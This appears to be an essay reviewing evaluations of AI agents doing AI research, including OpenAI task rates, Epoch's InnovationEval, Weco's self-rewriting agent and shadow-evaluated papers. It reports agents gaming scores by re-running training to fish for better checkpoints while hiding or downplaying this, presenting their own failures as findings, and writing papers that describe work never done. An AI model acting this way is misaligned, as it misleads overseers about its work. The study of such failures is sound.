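OpenAI published estimates by type of work for 1 August to 18 October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Someone who knew only the overall rate of 46% would underestimate how well agents monitor training runs and overestimate how well they write this kind of code.

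The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, with 40 monitoring tasks and 60 coding tasks, agents would succeed at about 47%. With 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks, the same agents would succeed at about 57%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not isolate a gain in ability. The figures could overstate progress if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, or understate it if they started to trust better agents with harder tasks.

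An aggregate score also depends on how unclear cases are handled. OpenAI's September charts left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear cases gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The 46% completion rate for two-to-four-hour tasks can't simply be extended to longer projects. If four-to-eight-hour tasks each consisted of two independent two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete about 21% of them (0.46²), but they actually complete 35%. This may be because agents can recover from early mistakes, or because researchers choose long tasks more carefully.

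The largest gap in a success rate for delegated tasks is the work that researchers don't delegate at all. In the September report, as quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that people "still set our research priorities" and judge which results to pursue. These decisions are a large part of doing research. The success rate is also a poor measure of how useful agents are. The median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, even though those agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

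### Averages that hide a fatal flaw

Partial credit can hide problems within a single task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organization, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. But on every task, the researchers would have rejected the same work or sent it back for revision if a colleague had submitted it.

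In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric can reward such an experiment for its working code, clear charts and complete write-up, even though its main conclusion is wrong.

The sample included only six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes the average understate AI's performance on the full range of Epoch's work. If a suite keeps dropping solved tasks, its average could stay flat while agents take over more of the job.

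A few unusual runs can also distort an aggregate. METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated certain runs. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. The discarded runs had supplied the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust.

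### Whether gains carry over to new tasks

Srikanth and colleagues provide the most direct test of transfer. Their system repeatedly rewrote a research agent's code, and it chose which rewrites to keep using tasks that involved training models, writing algorithms for contest-style optimization problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites, but every version of the agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so a better underlying model cannot explain the gains.

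After eight days, the final version scored 0.778 on these tasks, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco, the company behind the study, had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the starting agent, a version from rewrite 47, the final version from rewrite 85 and Weco's agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Were similar tasks part of the selection? | Best version |
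|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 10 | 10 | Yes | Final |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle contests) | 22 | 3 | Yes | Rewrite 47 |
| FML-bench (research codebases) | 18 | 3 | Yes | Final |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 1 | 3 | No | Rewrite 47 |

Both rewritten versions beat the starting agent on all four new benchmarks, and the final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on each. The final version had a higher selection score than rewrite 47, but rewrite 47 did better on two of the new benchmarks. A suite can therefore show that one agent is much better than another and still be a poor guide to which of two strong agents will do better elsewhere.

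The most striking result is on the weather task, where both rewritten versions found the same kind of change to the forecasting model's calculations in every run, while the starting agent and Weco's agent found a comparable solution at most once in three runs. Repeated runs on this one task show that the rewritten versions solve it reliably, but not that they would do as well in other unfamiliar fields.

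Some of the gains may also depend on the budget, since each agent had a fixed amount of money per task. The final version reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about seven times shorter on MLE-bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. Shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts, but this might matter less with a much larger budget.

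All four benchmarks give the agent a number to improve, so they show transfer only between tasks of that kind. Transfer can fail even between such tasks, as it did for the GPU kernels that were fast alone but not inside a training program. Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether a better research agent is better at improving research agents. They let rewrite 47 propose further rewrites and compared it with Weco's agent in the same role, with three runs of 50 steps each. Average final scores were 0.780 for rewrite 47 and 0.782 for Weco's agent. Rewrite 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's agent, but three runs are too few to establish a difference.

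### InnovationEval: inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a working method. The agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark compares the agent's technique with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The score is the agent's gain over a strong existing baseline as a share of SDPO's gain over the same baseline.

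Epoch tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable's technique produced no improvement.

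Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol did not mention its own at all. A benchmark with fixed seeds and a locked grader would have prevented much of this, but in an open-ended project someone has to read the logs to catch it.

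The 15% is strong evidence that these agents did not match SDPO, but it is a harsh measure of their research ability. Epoch chose a method that had worked, and human researchers also try many ideas that fail. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and count how often they matched SDPO. The result is also based on only one paper, and another method might be easier or harder to rediscover.

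Epoch also tested newer models, but GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This suggests that carrying out an idea was difficult for the models, apart from the difficulty of coming up with it. Such tests are also hard to turn into a trend line, because once models have trained on a paper, Epoch needs a new one, and the new task may not be equally hard.

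### Authors grading agents on their own questions

InnovationEval still gives the agent a metric to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the metric too in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results, a method they call a shadow evaluation. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was how a model for tabular data can detect that the nature of its input has changed.

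Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to language models, additional GPU credit, and full web access. The goal was to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, and the authors graded it using a conference review form.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
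| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The papers' authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

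The agents then abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tabular question, the agent there tried a few ways to detect a change without success and concluded that nothing inside the model could help, a conclusion that one of the human authors called "a huge leap". AI reviewers criticized the drafts round after round, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both still had more than half of their language-model budget when they finished.

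To check whether the scaffold was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's scaffold. Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did use a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

Two graded papers are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With no acceptances in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 84%. The scores and written reviews are more informative than the count, because they show that neither paper came close to acceptance. The same problems appeared in all five runs, including the two pilots.

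The grading was also open to bias. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and they published the reviews so others can check them. Anonymous peer review would remove some of these problems but add a lot of noise. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

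*Into the Unknown* (2026) reaches a similar result with a larger sample in the natural sciences and scientific machine learning. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to published research, in directions that scientists at US national laboratories had chosen from their own unpublished work. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The all-or-nothing standard doesn't show how close the papers came, but the integrity failures are serious even if the papers deserve partial credit. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in the final papers from the shadow evaluations, but those evaluations had too few runs to show how common such misreporting is.

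### Why these tests may understate ability

Agents can score below their ability when their budgets are small, as AISI's experiments with larger token limits showed. In the shadow evaluations, the original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time than the agents did. More time would probably not have helped the Opus runs, which left most of their money unspent, but Sol might have done better with more than $3,000.

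The scaffold may also have limited the agents' performance. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models forced 14 resets in the tabular run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought the scaffold's limitations might explain a failed run. However, the problems in the run with more resets were not noticeably different, and Codex produced similar problems. A scaffold built for long research projects might still do better than OpenClaw or Codex, since Srikanth and colleagues found substantial gains from rewriting only the scaffold.

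The choice of model also affects what a score shows. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. InnovationEval used Fable 5. If that version had the same limits, its failure to improve on the baseline is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's models can do.

The evidence from newer models is mixed. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a real contribution of ideas to frontier research, although people were involved and such accounts do not show how often it happens. The same researchers still criticized agents' research judgment. METR's November tests also suggest that this judgment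 is weak, because its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

AI can produce new results when it can check its own work. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. Machine-learning research often lacks such a check, because a bad choice of data can make a false conclusion look well supported. Epoch AI found that progress recently accelerated on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

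### Repeatable tasks and realistic ones

Narrow benchmarks and open-ended evaluations have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Narrow benchmark | Open-ended evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the metric | The benchmark designer | Often the agent, with experts judging the result |
| Sample | Often dozens of tasks, with repeated runs | One or two projects, or a few dozen at most |
| Grading | Automatic and repeatable | Slow, and dependent on the reviewer |
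| Explaining a gain | Easier, especially with limits on editing | Requires reading the logs |
| Main risk | Overstating ability by leaving out judgment | Drawing broad conclusions from a few cases |

Narrow benchmarks are most useful for determining whether one agent is better than another. A hundred runs with a common grader can detect a difference that two expert reviews would miss. Open-ended evaluations are better for finding out whether an agent can manage a whole project, because a benchmark that supplies a sound metric doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen one itself. Human attempts under the same conditions would make the results of open-ended evaluations easier to interpret. RE-Bench included such attempts, but only on narrow tasks.

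It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If companies can improve their models mainly by raising well-defined scores, narrow benchmarks cover more of the work that matters, and an agent with poor judgment could still speed up progress considerably. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains in areas such as efficiency, where success is easy to measure, but doubt that these gains will lead to explosive progress in all areas.

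METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This suggests agents can accelerate AI development before they can run an open-ended project alone. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also measured the acceleration on clearly defined tasks, so it may not extend to the kind of research the agents did worst on.
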